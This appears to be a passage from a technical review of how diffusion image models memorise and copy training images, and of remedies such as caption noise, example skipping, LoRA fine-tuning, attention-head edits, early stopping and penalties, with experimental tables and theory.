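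A few random words in a caption do little to reduce memorisation because the rest of the caption still identifies the image. Replacing the whole caption removes the link between caption and image, but only in the 40 per cent of training steps where this is done. A follow-up, *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), instead trains on more general captions, which should lead more images to share similar descriptions.

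Changing captions does not necessarily harm image quality. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, trained more than 50 models on ImageNet and CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. They assigned a wrong class label or another image's caption to as many as 20 per cent of the images. When up to about 7.5 per cent were wrong, the models generated better and more varied images than those trained without these errors. With more errors, most measures of quality and variety worsened again.

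The resulting method adds a little fresh noise to every label or caption embedding at each training step. On ImageNet, the FID fell from 9.4 to 6.9 for one model and from 6.8 to 5.5 for another. On captioned images, it fell from 19.9 to 17.9. A theoretical analysis shows that, for data made of bell-shaped clusters, such noise makes the generated data more varied and brings it closer to the true distribution. The proof requires the noise to weaken as the number of training examples per class grows, so it supports only slight corruption.

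These results seem to conflict with the finding that random labels cause copying, probably because of a difference in how many images share a label. ImageNet has more than a thousand photographs per class, and a few wrong labels do not change that. A wrong caption that is unique to one image and fixed throughout training can still make the network copy that image, as the arbitrary labels did on CIFAR-10. Adding new noise to the captions at each step is therefore a safer way to prevent copying than corrupting them once before training. The main results of Chen and colleagues measure quality and variety, not how much copying their method prevents.

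### Skipping suspicious examples

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, leave the captions alone and drop individual examples from training once the model appears to have memorised them. They compare the noise that the network predicts with the caption and with a blank. In the notation used here, the size of the difference is

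$$\frac{\lVert D(x;\sigma,c)-D(x;\sigma,\text{blank})\rVert}{\sigma} .$$

With a blank caption and strong noise, the denoiser returns a blurry average of many images. An ordinary caption changes this average somewhat, but a memorised caption replaces it with one particular picture, so the difference from the blank-caption output is unusually large.

The test covered 500 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1 produce copies, along with 2,000 other prompts. When the difference was measured at only the first generation step of a single image, it was larger for a randomly chosen memorised prompt than for a randomly chosen ordinary one 96 per cent of the time.

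During training, their rule computes the difference for every example and leaves any example above a threshold out of the loss. The model has already learned from that example, so skipping it should do little harm. In effect, the rule applies early stopping to each example separately. The extra network evaluation it needs, with the blank caption, lengthened a fine-tuning run from about nine hours to ten.

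To test the rule, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 120,000 ordinary LAION pairs and 200 pairs repeated 200 times each, so a quarter of the training examples were repeats. The rule reduced similarity to the repeated images and kept a better match between prompt and picture than adding random words to the captions did. Adding random words was a weak baseline, though, because adding or substituting them during training had not reduced copying at all in the experiments by Somepalli and colleagues, whose most effective method was to use many captions.

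The threshold needs care because a caption may change the picture a great deal for good reasons, such as when it names a famous building. Small datasets are a more serious problem. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that such rules are impractical for fine-tuning on a few images of a person or a style, because they depend on selecting data. If the model memorises all of the images, the rule leaves nothing to train on.

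Gu and colleagues mention a related proposal by Liu and colleagues (2024), who discard examples with an unusually small loss and combine the weights of several models. A low loss can be a sign of memorisation even in a model without captions, but simple images can also have a low loss because they are easy to denoise. The loss also depends strongly on the noise level, so a sensible threshold would have to vary with it.

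### Image and caption corruption together

Shah and colleagues tested whether their method of corrupting images only at high noise levels helps a text-to-image model. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 LAION pairs with and without this corruption. They also combined it with two remedies for captions: noise on the text embedding, and the method of Wen and colleagues.

| Training | Mean similarity | Similarity exceeded by top 5% | CLIP score | FID |
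|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.378 | 0.649 | 0.306 | 18.2 |
| Image corruption | 0.373 | 0.636 | 0.305 | 18.3 |
| Caption noise | 0.319 | 0.573 | 0.302 | 20.6 |
| Caption noise and image corruption | 0.308 | 0.547 | 0.306 | 21.3 |
| Wen's method | 0.208 | 0.300 | 0.293 | 21.4 |
| Wen's method and image corruption | 0.192 | 0.267 | 0.293 | 20.7 |

Image corruption alone lowers the mean similarity by about 1 per cent, while Wen's method lowers it by 45 per cent. The formula for unique captions explains most of this difference. At high noise, the model trains on one noisy copy of each image, and a unique caption leads it to that copy. Corruption changes the stored copy, but the same caption still leads the model to the clean image at low noise.

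Adding image corruption to a caption remedy reduces copying slightly further. It may act on the copying that remains when the caption no longer determines the picture. FID changes by less than one point between the last two rows and between the two rows with caption noise, and in opposite directions, so these changes may be due to chance.

The caption remedies have a clearer downside. Caption noise raises the FID by 2.4 points, while Wen's method raises it by 3.3 and slightly lowers the CLIP score. The table does not include the use of many captions per image, which was the strongest remedy in the earlier tests and did not raise the FID there.

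### Fine-tuning fewer weights

Fine-tuning is where copying is easiest to provoke, since a large model trains on a few hundred or thousand images. One response is to let training change only a small part of the model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns an addition to it,

$$W + AB ,$$

where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. For a matrix of 1,280 by 1,280, full fine-tuning changes about 1.6 million weights, while a rank of 16 means learning about 41,000.

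Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 to 2,000 Imagenette photographs, using either the prompt "a picture" for every image or a prompt that named one of the ten classes. The table shows the percentage of copies.

| Fine-tuning | 400 images, same prompt | 400 images, class prompts | 800 images, class prompts | 2,000 images, class prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 21.95 | 46.89 | 20.46 | 0.21 |
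| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 0.76 | 8.77 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.08 | 5.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In full fine-tuning on 400 images, using just ten different prompts more than doubled copying. LoRA greatly reduced it, and lower ranks reduced it more. The number of trainable weights cannot fully explain this, because a rank of 1,024 for a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix has 2.6 million trainable weights, more than the matrix itself. People usually apply LoRA only to a model's attention layers, so leaving the other layers unchanged may have mattered as much as the rank.

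Rank 16 may also be too restrictive for someone who wants a model fine-tuned on pictures of one product to learn that product's details.

*MemControl* (Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) searches automatically for the parts of a model to train. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 110,000 chest X-rays with radiology reports. Removing duplicates does not solve memorisation with these scans, because different patients' X-rays look so similar and many share the same text.

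The outer loop of the search proposes on/off settings for switches that control which attention layers or blocks may change. Depending on the fine-tuning method, there are 13 or 16 switches, giving 8,192 or 65,536 possible combinations. The inner loop fine-tunes the model with the proposed settings. The outer loop then scores the result on image quality and on the difference between predictions with and without the text, a measure that Wen's team introduced. An evolutionary algorithm uses the scores to propose better combinations. To save time, the search runs on a small subset of the data, and fine-tuning on the full set uses only the chosen combination.

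The best combinations changed as little as 0.019 per cent of the weights, roughly 170,000 out of 890 million. Dutt and colleagues report that these combinations balanced quality and copying better than full fine-tuning, Wen's method or random words in the prompts. Because a search that selects for a low warning signal might find models that suppress the signal rather than the copying, Dutt and colleagues also measured the distance from each generated scan to its nearest training scan and ran an extraction attack like the one on Stable Diffusion. The search requires many fine-tuning runs, but the combinations it found also worked on non-medical images, so other users might not have to repeat it.

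### Where the caption takes effect

Two papers from autumn 2026 examine how the network's internals turn a caption into a copy of a training image. Both change only the generation process. In Stable Diffusion, the caption affects the picture through 16 cross-attention layers, where each part of the image draws information from the caption's words. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel.

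*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared how each attention head distributes its attention when given the prompt and when given a blank prompt. For memorised prompts, a few heads in the first four layers changed far more than the others. Weakening the three heads that changed most in each layer clearly reduced copying, weakening three random heads reduced it moderately, and weakening the three that changed least had almost no effect. These results show that the heads contribute to the copying, which a correlation alone would not.

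The method removes from these heads only the part of the signal that the prompt adds. On 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the mean SSCD similarity to the training image fell from 0.512 to 0.158, while the CLIP score fell from 0.301 to 0.259. Doing the same in all 16 layers lowered the similarity to 0.069 but cut the CLIP score to 0.174, so the pictures no longer matched the prompts well. The method also worked on a version of the model fine-tuned on 2,500 captioned photographs, where it gave a better balance between low similarity and prompt match than the six other generation-time methods compared.

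In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) spread each image region's attention over neighbouring words of the prompt during the early denoising steps. They then double the weight of the prompt's words and reduce the weight of the filler that pads the prompt to a fixed length. The idea is that a copy depends on attention heavily concentrated on a few words, while a new picture of the same subject can use the whole prompt.

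They also tested whether a large text signal causes copying or only accompanies it. The text signal is the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, and they changed its size and direction separately. Shrinking the original signal to the size their method produces lowered the mean similarity only from 0.547 to 0.499. Using the new direction at the original size lowered it to 0.343, about as much as changing both. The size of the signal is therefore a good warning sign, but shrinking it does not remove most of the copying.

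The loss of quality depends on the model. On DeepFloyd IF, settings chosen for Stable Diffusion roughly halved the number of pictures that copied a training image's template, from 56 to 29 out of 144, but a score that predicts human preference fell from 0.40 to 0.11. Joo and colleagues also tried applying the method only to prompts that Wen's detector flags, which leaves most ordinary prompts unaffected. Mean similarity on memorised prompts then fell only to 0.348, compared with 0.208 when they treated every prompt, because the detector missed some memorised prompts.

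## The case for relying on dataset size and training time

Most of the copying in experiments so far came from models trained on a few hundred or a few thousand images, often for much longer than usual. Large image generators train on millions of images and copy few of them, mostly repeated images with distinctive captions. The case against explicit regularisation is that dataset size and training time explain most of this difference. A model learns to generate good images before it starts to copy, and the interval between the two grows with the number of training images. With enough images, an engineer only has to stop training inside that interval, and a limited budget usually ends training before copying starts anyway.

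### Good images first, copies later

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. They used plain gradient descent with momentum and a fixed learning rate, which makes the number of steps easy to interpret. At 40 points during each run, they generated 10,000 images, computed the FID against held-out faces and counted copies with the one-third rule.

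With a network of 4 million parameters, the FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps for every training image. If $N$ is the number of training images,

$$t_{\text{gen}} \approx 100{,}000, \qquad t_{\text{mem}} \approx 300\,N .$$

At about 300 training steps per image, copying should start at about 307,000 steps for 1,024 faces and 9.8 million for 32,768. With 1,024 faces, the model produced no copies at 190,000 steps, when its FID was 35.1, but 47.2 per cent of its images were copies at 1.62 million steps. A million faces would allow 300 million steps before copying starts. On the hardware used, two million steps took about 50 hours, so 300 million would take about ten months, even for this small model.

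Across three models with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, the number of training steps needed to generate good images ($t_{\text{gen}}$) and the number before copying starts ($t_{\text{mem}}$) were both inversely proportional to the network's width. Doubling the width therefore halves both times and leaves their ratio unchanged. If this held for much larger models, scaling up would not reduce the relative safety margin between the two times. Bonnaire and colleagues say that three widths are too few to settle whether it does.

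At a noise level of about 0.14, the losses on training and held-out images were nearly identical at first and separated later, at a time that was also proportional to $N$. They always separated some time before the first copies appeared. With 32,768 faces, the losses were still close after 11 million steps.

The figure of 300 steps per image is specific to this set-up. In a smaller test on synthetic data, training with Adam instead of plain gradient descent still produced both stages, but in far fewer steps. The number of steps before copying began was still proportional to $N$. Marion and Wu report that Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart independently found the same proportionality in 2025.

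### Why more images delay copying

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the two times with a random-features model, a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the second. The output is linear in the trained weights, so the training equations have an exact solution. This solution splits into independent directions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that measures how strongly training pushes along it. The error in a direction shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the training time. After a time of 5, a direction with $\lambda = 1$ is 99 per cent learned, while one with $\lambda = 0.001$ is only 0.5 per cent learned.

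They calculated the eigenvalues for Gaussian data with $d$ values per example, using many more hidden units $p$ than training examples $N$. About $d$ directions have large eigenvalues that do not depend on $N$. The network learns these directions first, and they carry the broad shape of the true score. About $N$ directions have small eigenvalues and carry the details of the training examples. At low noise the smallest of these eigenvalues is roughly proportional to $p/N$, so the time to learn the details grows in proportion to $N$. The remaining directions affect neither the training loss nor the held-out loss.

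Informally, the factor $N$ arises because the loss is an average over all $N$ training images. A feature that every image shares gets the full gradient whatever the size of the dataset, but a detail in only one image gets $1/N$ of it.

The delay persists even when the network sees each image as often in a large dataset as in a small one. Bonnaire and colleagues trained on sets of 128 to 512 faces, using the whole set in every step, and copying still started at a time proportional to $N$.

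If the training set is larger than the number of hidden units, the random-features model cannot represent the empirical score, and even unlimited training does not cause copying. Bonnaire and colleagues distinguish this effect of network size from the effect of stopping training before copying begins. Their mathematics covers only the loss on Gaussian data, so the evidence that copies appear on the same schedule comes from their experiments with faces.

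### Copying on CIFAR-10

Gu and colleagues trained EDM on different numbers of CIFAR-10 photographs. The model produced no copies when trained on all 50,000, but over 90 per cent of its outputs were copies when it was trained on 1,000 for 40,000 epochs. In the standard 4,000 epochs, the share of copies stayed close to zero with 20,000 or 10,000 photographs and became noticeable with 5,000 or 2,000. Even after 40,000 epochs, the model trained on 5,000 photographs could not reproduce a large share of them.

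Epochs are a poor measure of how much training these runs involved. The long run on 1,000 photographs took about 78,000 steps, while 4,000 epochs on 50,000 photographs is about 390,000, so the model that copied had trained for a fifth as many steps as the one that did not. If the training time needed to reach the same stage grows in proportion to $N$, a model trained on all of CIFAR-10 would reach it after 3.9 million steps, ten times the standard length.

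Smaller images are also much easier to memorise, presumably because each contains less to store. Gu and colleagues found that the largest training set at which 90 per cent of generated images were still copies was about 1,000 photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, just over 4,000 at 16 by 16, and about 8,000 at 8 by 8. More varied images were slightly harder to memorise.

Architecture affected copying more than variety did. When trained on the same 1,000 photographs, a U-Net design called DDPM++ produced copies in more than 90 per cent of its images, and a related design, NCSN++, in about 45 per cent. The two designs encode the noise level differently, and giving DDPM++ the encoding from NCSN++ substantially reduced its copying. A design choice made for other reasons can have as much effect as a deliberate regulariser, though it may only slow copying.

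### What a large learning rate rules out

Like early stopping, a large learning rate can act as a restraint from the optimiser. Marion and Wu summarise a 2025 result by Wu, Marion, Biau and Boyer that a large learning rate keeps gradient descent away from the solution that copies, because gradient descent is not stable there. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature $c$, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so gradient descent can settle only where $\eta c$ is below 2. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a curvature of 150, the factor is $-0.5$, and the weight settles after overshooting a few times. With a curvature of 300, the factor is $-2$, and the distance doubles at every step.

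The training-loss minimum at which a diffusion model copies its data is typically sharp, as a rough calculation with two training points, $-1$ and $+1$, illustrates. In a network with one layer of ReLU units, a unit with incoming weight $b$ and outgoing weight $a$ adds $ab$ to the slope of the denoiser once it switches on. If it switches on near zero, it is active for about half the noisy inputs, those around $+1$, and the curvature of the loss in its two weights is about $a^2+b^2$, which is at least $2ab$. When several units share the slope, their curvatures add up, so the total curvature is at least twice the total slope. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is stable only where the curvature is below about $2/\eta$, so the slope cannot exceed about $1/\eta$, which is 100 for a learning rate of 0.01. The perfect denoiser has a slope of $1/\sigma^2$ at zero, which exceeds 100 when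 the noise level $\sigma$ falls below 0.1.

At such low noise, the gentle ramp that Zeno and colleagues found fits the training data almost as well as the steep step. So a large learning rate pushes a small network towards the ramp, much as weight decay does. Marion and Wu point out that the stability argument describes only where training can end. It does not cover a model whose training stops before that point, which is how people train diffusion models in practice.

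### Marion and Wu's experiments

Marion and Wu tested these ideas together, using class-conditional U-Nets trained by Adam on CIFAR-10. They varied the training set from 2,048 to 16,384 photographs, the network from 3 to 201 million parameters, the batch from 16 to 128 images, and the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0004, close to the value at which training failed. They counted memorisation as starting when the held-out loss separated from the training loss. They measured image quality with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the features of real and generated images onto random lines and compares the two distributions along each line. The table shows what happened when they increased each setting.

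| Increase in | Onset of memorisation | Best quality before onset |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | later, in proportion | better |
| Network size | earlier | better |
| Batch size | earlier, in proportion | worse |
| Learning rate | later, relative to the size of the steps | better |

A larger dataset and a larger network both improve quality, but they move the onset of memorisation in opposite directions. Marion and Wu conclude that a single ratio of network size to dataset size cannot explain memorisation, and that the path training takes also matters. Batch size affected when memorisation began but not how fast the share of copies rose afterwards, although Marion and Wu had expected the extra randomness of small batches to slow that rise.

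Their result on batch size is hard to reconcile with the full-batch runs of Bonnaire and colleagues. If copying starts earlier in proportion to the batch size, its onset depends on the number of passes through the data, and a model that uses the whole dataset in every step should start copying after the same number of steps whatever $N$ is. Bonnaire and colleagues found instead that the number of steps grew with $N$. The two groups used different optimisers and ranges of batch size, which may explain the disagreement. Gu and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and kept the number of epochs fixed. Going from 128 to 896 images per batch then raised copying only from 89.5 to 92.8 per cent with 1,000 photographs, and from 56.7 to 62.0 per cent with 2,000. A number of steps that is safe at one batch size and learning rate may therefore not be safe at another.

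Marion and Wu found that the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again during training, a pattern called double descent. They had expected it to fall until memorisation began and then rise. The pattern appeared whether they compared the generated images with the training photographs or with held-out ones. In the middle phase the training loss was already low, but the generated images were far from the real distribution. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learned some noise levels before others, but the losses at separate noise levels showed no meaningful pattern. The FID curves of Bonnaire and colleagues have a similar bump with 1,024 faces, but there was none in experiments on ImageNet. Copying might explain the final fall, since copies score well on such distances, but it does not explain the rise before it.

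Marion and Wu argue that researchers largely know why diffusion models do not memorise in large-scale use. Memorisation takes a training time that grows in proportion to the dataset size, and training stops long before then. They would rather study what a model learns before that time. Their experiments support this argument to some extent, because they struggled to find any set-up that gave reasonable images and also led to copying within a feasible amount of training. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether all their findings hold for larger models and datasets, and their largest dataset had only 16,384 photographs.

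### Three phases in a kernel model

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (August 2026) gives the most detailed theory of what happens between the point when a model generates good images and the point when it copies its training images. It studies kernel models, which describe very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Such a model measures the similarity of two noisy images as a function of the inner product of their pixel values. It is flexible enough to represent the empirical score, so the model itself does not prevent copying. The theory assumes that $N$ and $d$ are large and of similar size, and it treats each noise level separately.

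In high dimensions, two different images are nearly at right angles, and the function that measures their similarity is close to linear. Only noisy versions of the same image are similar enough for the function's nonlinear part to matter. The learned denoiser therefore consists of one linear map that acts everywhere and a narrow bump around each training image.

At training times $t$ of about $d$, the linear map learns the covariance of the data, starting with the directions that vary most, and the held-out error reaches its minimum. The bumps develop on a timescale proportional to $N$. At much longer times, such as $d^2$ or $d^3$, the bumps let the model fit its training data almost perfectly, and the training error falls like $d/t$, while the linear map loses the covariance and acts as if every input were pure noise. The model reaches the empirical score, and starts to copy training examples,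 only after training for longer than any fixed power of $d$.

The noisy image is $\alpha$ times the clean image plus $\sigma$ times the noise, with $\alpha^2 = 1-\sigma^2$, and the network predicts the noise. On held-out images, an overfitted model that treats the whole input as noise has an average squared error of $\alpha^2 v/\sigma^2$ per pixel, where $v$ is the average variance of the pixels. A model that copies has twice that error, because it also subtracts a training image that is about as large as the true clean image and nearly at right angles to it. For uncorrelated Gaussian data with $v = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.6$, the best possible error is 0.64, the overfitted model's error is 1.78 and the copying model's is 3.56. Predicting no noise would give 1. At $\sigma = 0.95$ the three errors are only 0.10, 0.11 and 0.22, so overfitting does little harm at high noise.

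An overfitted model of this kind does not generate copies, because the path from noise to image stays nearly at right angles to every training image and so misses the bumps. The paper proves this for training times up to about $d^{7/6}$ and suggests that it holds for longer. However, the model's samples follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution and have none of the finer structure of a photograph.

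The kernel theory is limited in what it can explain about real networks. In the experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, copying began soon after the training and held-out losses separated, and both times were proportional to $N$. The theory predicts a far longer interval between them. The kernel paper attributes the difference between its samples and realistic images to feature learning and architecture, which the model lacks. The same omission could explain why real networks start copying so much sooner after the losses separate.

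### A penalty as a stopping time

The kernel paper also analyses an explicit penalty, which allows a direct comparison with early stopping. The ridge penalty adds $\kappa/d^2$ times the squared norm of the learned function to the loss. In a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the penalised model learns the fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa/d)$ of what unlimited training would teach it. Unpenalised training that stops at time $t$ learns the fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. The two behave alike if

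$$\kappa = \frac{d}{t} .$$

| $\lambda t$ | Learned by time $t$ | Learned with penalty $\kappa = d/t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% |

A regularisation penalty and early stopping both let the network learn the easy directions while suppressing the difficult ones, which contain the details of individual images. The two methods are not exactly equivalent, but the kernel paper finds the same phases when the penalty is weakened as when training is lengthened.

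A moderate penalty keeps the denoiser close to the linear map. In a direction where the training images have variance $v$, the model's estimate of the noise is the noisy input multiplied by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\kappa+\sigma^2+\alpha^2 v\,\dfrac{\kappa}{\kappa+\beta}} ,$$

where $\beta$ measures how curved the similarity function is. The ideal multiplier for Gaussian data is $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\alpha^2 v)$. The table gives both for $\sigma = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, in one direction with a large variance and one with a small variance.

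| Penalty $\kappa$ | Matching stopping time | Multiplier, $v = 5$ | Multiplier, $v = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d$ | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | $10\,d$ | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 0.001 | $1{,}000\,d$ | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| ideal | – | 0.17 | 1.42 |

With $\kappa = 1$ the model handles the high-variance direction almost perfectly but removes too little noise from the other. With $\kappa = 0.001$ both multipliers are close to 1.67, the value for an input of pure noise, so the model treats the two directions almost identically. In this theory the model copies only if $\kappa$ shrinks faster than any power of $1/d$, so almost any penalty prevents copying, but the penalty must be moderate to give a good denoiser.

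The equations also show what happens when someone uses both methods. Training a penalised model for a time $t$ teaches it the fraction

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\kappa/d}\,\Bigl(1-e^{-(\lambda+\kappa/d)\,t}\Bigr).$$

For a direction with $\lambda t = 1$, the model learns 63 per cent of the unpenalised solution without a penalty, 61 per cent if the penalty is a tenth of $d/t$, and 9 per cent if it is ten times $d/t$. Whichever of training time and the penalty is more restrictive determines the result, so a penalty hardly matters unless training runs longer than about $d/\kappa$. This is the best theoretical reason to think that explicit penalties are redundant in large-scale training. It also agrees with the weight-decay experiments of Gu and colleagues, who saw a large effect from strong decay in runs ten times the usual length.

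The equivalence applies to a penalty on the norm of the function in a kernel model. Weight decay in a network with normalisation layers is a different operation, and so is the penalty on the size of the score that Baptista and colleagues tested. That penalty shrinks the score by the same factor in every direction, while early stopping holds back only the directions that are learned slowly. Early stopping is also easier to tune, because a single training run passes through every possible stopping time, whereas each penalty strength needs its own run.

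### Where the margin is thin

The argument is weakest for small datasets. In the experiments with faces, $t_{\text{gen}}$ and $t_{\text{mem}}$ coincide at about 330 images. With fewer images, the network starts to copy before it generates good pictures, so no stopping time gives both quality and novelty. Many applications, such as a model of one person's face or one artist's style, have far fewer images.

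Fine-tuning shrinks the margin against memorisation even if the original model was trained on billions of images. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion, copies were common with a few hundred photographs and had almost vanished with 2,000. Dataset size does prevent copying here, but the relevant size is that of the fine-tuning dataset.

Diffusion models also start to memorise repeated images after less training than the size of the whole dataset suggests. If one photograph occurs $k$ times among $N$ examples, the network trains on it as often as it would on a photograph that occurs once in a dataset of $N/k$ examples. In the experiment by López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, some photographs occurred 800 times among 62,616 examples, which is about as often as a single photograph in a dataset of 78. Captions also affect how soon copying starts. The model trained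 with a unique label for every CIFAR-10 photograph copied heavily within a training time that produced no copies without labels.

Small networks also need to be stopped in time. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the training time at which copying starts is inversely proportional to network width, but their smaller networks still copied when training continued. Only a network too small to represent the empirical score could train indefinitely without copying. Baptista and colleagues, who tested early stopping and small networks alongside their score penalty, wrote in 2025 that the mechanisms of implicit regularisation were not well understood. Marion and Wu have since claimed that the question is largely resolved, but their claim concerns large datasets, where copying is least likely.

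Stopping in time also requires knowing when copying will start, which FID does not show. In the experiments with faces, the gap between the training loss and the held-out loss gave an early warning, but measuring it takes images that the model has not trained on, and someone with only 50 photographs may not be able to spare any. Another option is to generate images and look for copies, but finding none among 10,000, as in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 10,000. An explicit penalty removes the need to choose when to stop, but choosing its strength still requires held-out images or a search for copies.

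## Does less copying mean worse images?

Researchers disagree about whether reducing copying also reduces image quality. If it does, choosing the strength of a regulariser means deciding how much quality to give up for fewer copies. Some argue that quality and copying rise together because convincing detail comes from fitting the training images closely. Others argue that copying is a form of overfitting, so a model that overfits less should also match the true distribution better.

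The disagreement is about weak and moderate regularisers. If quality and copying rise together, the images get worse as soon as copying starts to fall. If they can change independently, copying falls at first while quality holds steady or improves, and the images get worse only when the regulariser also stops the model from learning the distribution. Both sides expect a very strong regulariser to ruin the images, so a bad result at one strong setting, such as a weight decay of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, doesn't show which side is right.

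Some changes to training affect quality but hardly affect copying. Most diffusion models generate images with a running average of their weights, which smooths out fluctuations between training steps. Gu and colleagues found that the length of this average affects FID a good deal. But copying stayed between 90 and 92 per cent with 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and between 58 and 61 per cent with 2,000, whether they averaged over many steps or none. In Marion and Wu's sweeps, more data and a larger network both improved quality, but more data delayed copying and a larger network made it start earlier. Quality and copying therefore have no fixed relationship, though these results don't show whether a regulariser can reduce copying without making images worse.

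### Why FID cannot decide the question

The obvious test, strengthening a regulariser and tracking the memorisation ratio and FID, is flawed because FID does not penalise copying the training images, which are themselves a random sample from the true distribution. A model that returned each of 50,000 training photographs exactly once would, on average, get the same FID against held-out photographs as a perfect generator that made 50,000 new images. Against the training photographs, it would get an FID of zero, better than the perfect generator's.

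Marion and Wu explain with the triangle inequality why distances to training and test images behave alike. The square root of the FID is a true distance, so for a set of generated images $G$,

$$\Bigl|\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(G,\text{train})}-\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(G,\text{test})}\Bigr| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(\text{train},\text{test})} .$$

If the FID between the training and test photographs is 1, a model with an FID of 16 against the training set must have an FID between 9 and 25 against the test set, however many copies it makes. That range allows a visible difference, but Marion and Wu saw little or none.

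Copying can raise the FID when the dataset is very small. A model that copies 300 photographs can produce only 300 distinct images, and their mean and covariance are poor estimates of the true ones. Uneven copying also raises the FID, as it did in the experiment with planted duplicates. As copying increases, the FID can therefore rise, fall or stay level, depending on dataset size, how evenly the model copies, and which photographs are the reference.

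### When overfitting does harm

Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* that overfitting damages a diffusion model. They prove that training loss and held-out loss cannot both be close to their minimum unless the training set is extremely large.

The reason is that the two losses reward different scores. In the example with training points at $-1$ and $+1$, take a noisy value of 0.9 at $\sigma = 0.1$. The empirical score there is 10, and the bell curve's true score is about $-0.9$. Whatever value a network returns, it is at least 5.4 away from one of them. For any fixed score function and noise level, Farghly and colleagues show that

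$$E_{\text{train}}+E_{\text{test}} \;\ge\; \tfrac12 J .$$

Here $E_{\text{train}}$ is the average squared distance from the empirical score over noisy training images, $E_{\text{test}}$ is the average squared distance from the true score over noisy new images, and $J$ is the average squared difference between the empirical and true scores over noisy training images. All three are also averaged over random draws of the training set. For smooth data, $J$ grows without limit as the noise vanishes.

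A trained network is not a fixed function, because it depends on the training set, so their main theorem follows the generation process instead. If the training error is small at every noise level, the model generates something very close to slightly noisy training images. If the held-out error is small, it generates something very close to slightly noisy images from the true distribution. Both can happen only if the two distributions nearly coincide, which for a common weighting of the noise levels requires at least

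$$N \ge \bigl(8\sigma\sqrt{d}\bigr)^{-d'/2}$$

training images. In this formula $\sigma$ is the lowest noise level used in training, $d$ is the number of pixel values and $d'$ is the number of independent ways in which realistic images vary.

Farghly and colleagues conclude that most practical models fall far short of this number, but the formula supports a weaker claim. If CIFAR-10 photographs vary in 30 independent ways, the bound is only 6 images at EDM's lowest noise level of 0.002, about 200,000 at 0.001 and about $10^{20}$ at 0.0001. The number actually needed at 0.002 is probably much larger than 6, but the theorem does not prove that.

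The theorem's definition of a small error is also very strict. With this weighting, the squared error of the score, summed over all pixel values and noise levels, must be at most 1/32, or about 0.00001 per pixel value on CIFAR-10. Practical image models probably have much larger errors. The theorem rules out a model that is almost perfect on both losses, but not one that does reasonably well on both.

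In a linear network, the damage arises in directions where the training images don't vary. Suppose there are 10 training images with 100 pixel values each, drawn from a distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The training images vary in at most 10 directions. In the other 90, the network that minimises the training loss treats every deviation as noise, so its score is $-x/\sigma^2$ when it should be $-x/(1+\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ that is $-100x$ instead of about $-x$. In ordinary regression, the training data would not constrain the network in those 90 directions, and the usual solution with the smallest weights would ignore them, which is often harmless. Diffusion training adds noise in every direction, so the loss determines the network's output in all 100 directions, and the output is wrong in those 90.

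This linear network overfits badly but does not copy its training images. It generates random mixtures of the 10 images, because a linear score cannot pull a sample towards any one of them. A network can therefore have poor held-out loss without copying, although large networks eventually show both.

Farghly and colleagues then trained U-Nets on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for a million steps, with a dropout rate of 0.1, and measured the held-out loss on all 10,000 test photographs. They varied the base width from 2 to 128 channels and kept the checkpoint with the lowest training loss. The narrowest networks made poor images, medium-width networks made new images, and the widest reproduced training photographs. As the width increased, the held-out loss fell, then rose, and did not fall again.

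Dropout at 0.1 did not stop the widest networks from copying. All the runs used the same rate, so we can't tell from them how much dropout helped. The runs were also unusually long, at 1,000 steps per training photograph. In experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, which used a different optimiser, copies appeared after about 300 steps per image. When Farghly and colleagues looked at earlier checkpoints, they found a stopping time at which the held-out loss did not grow with width.

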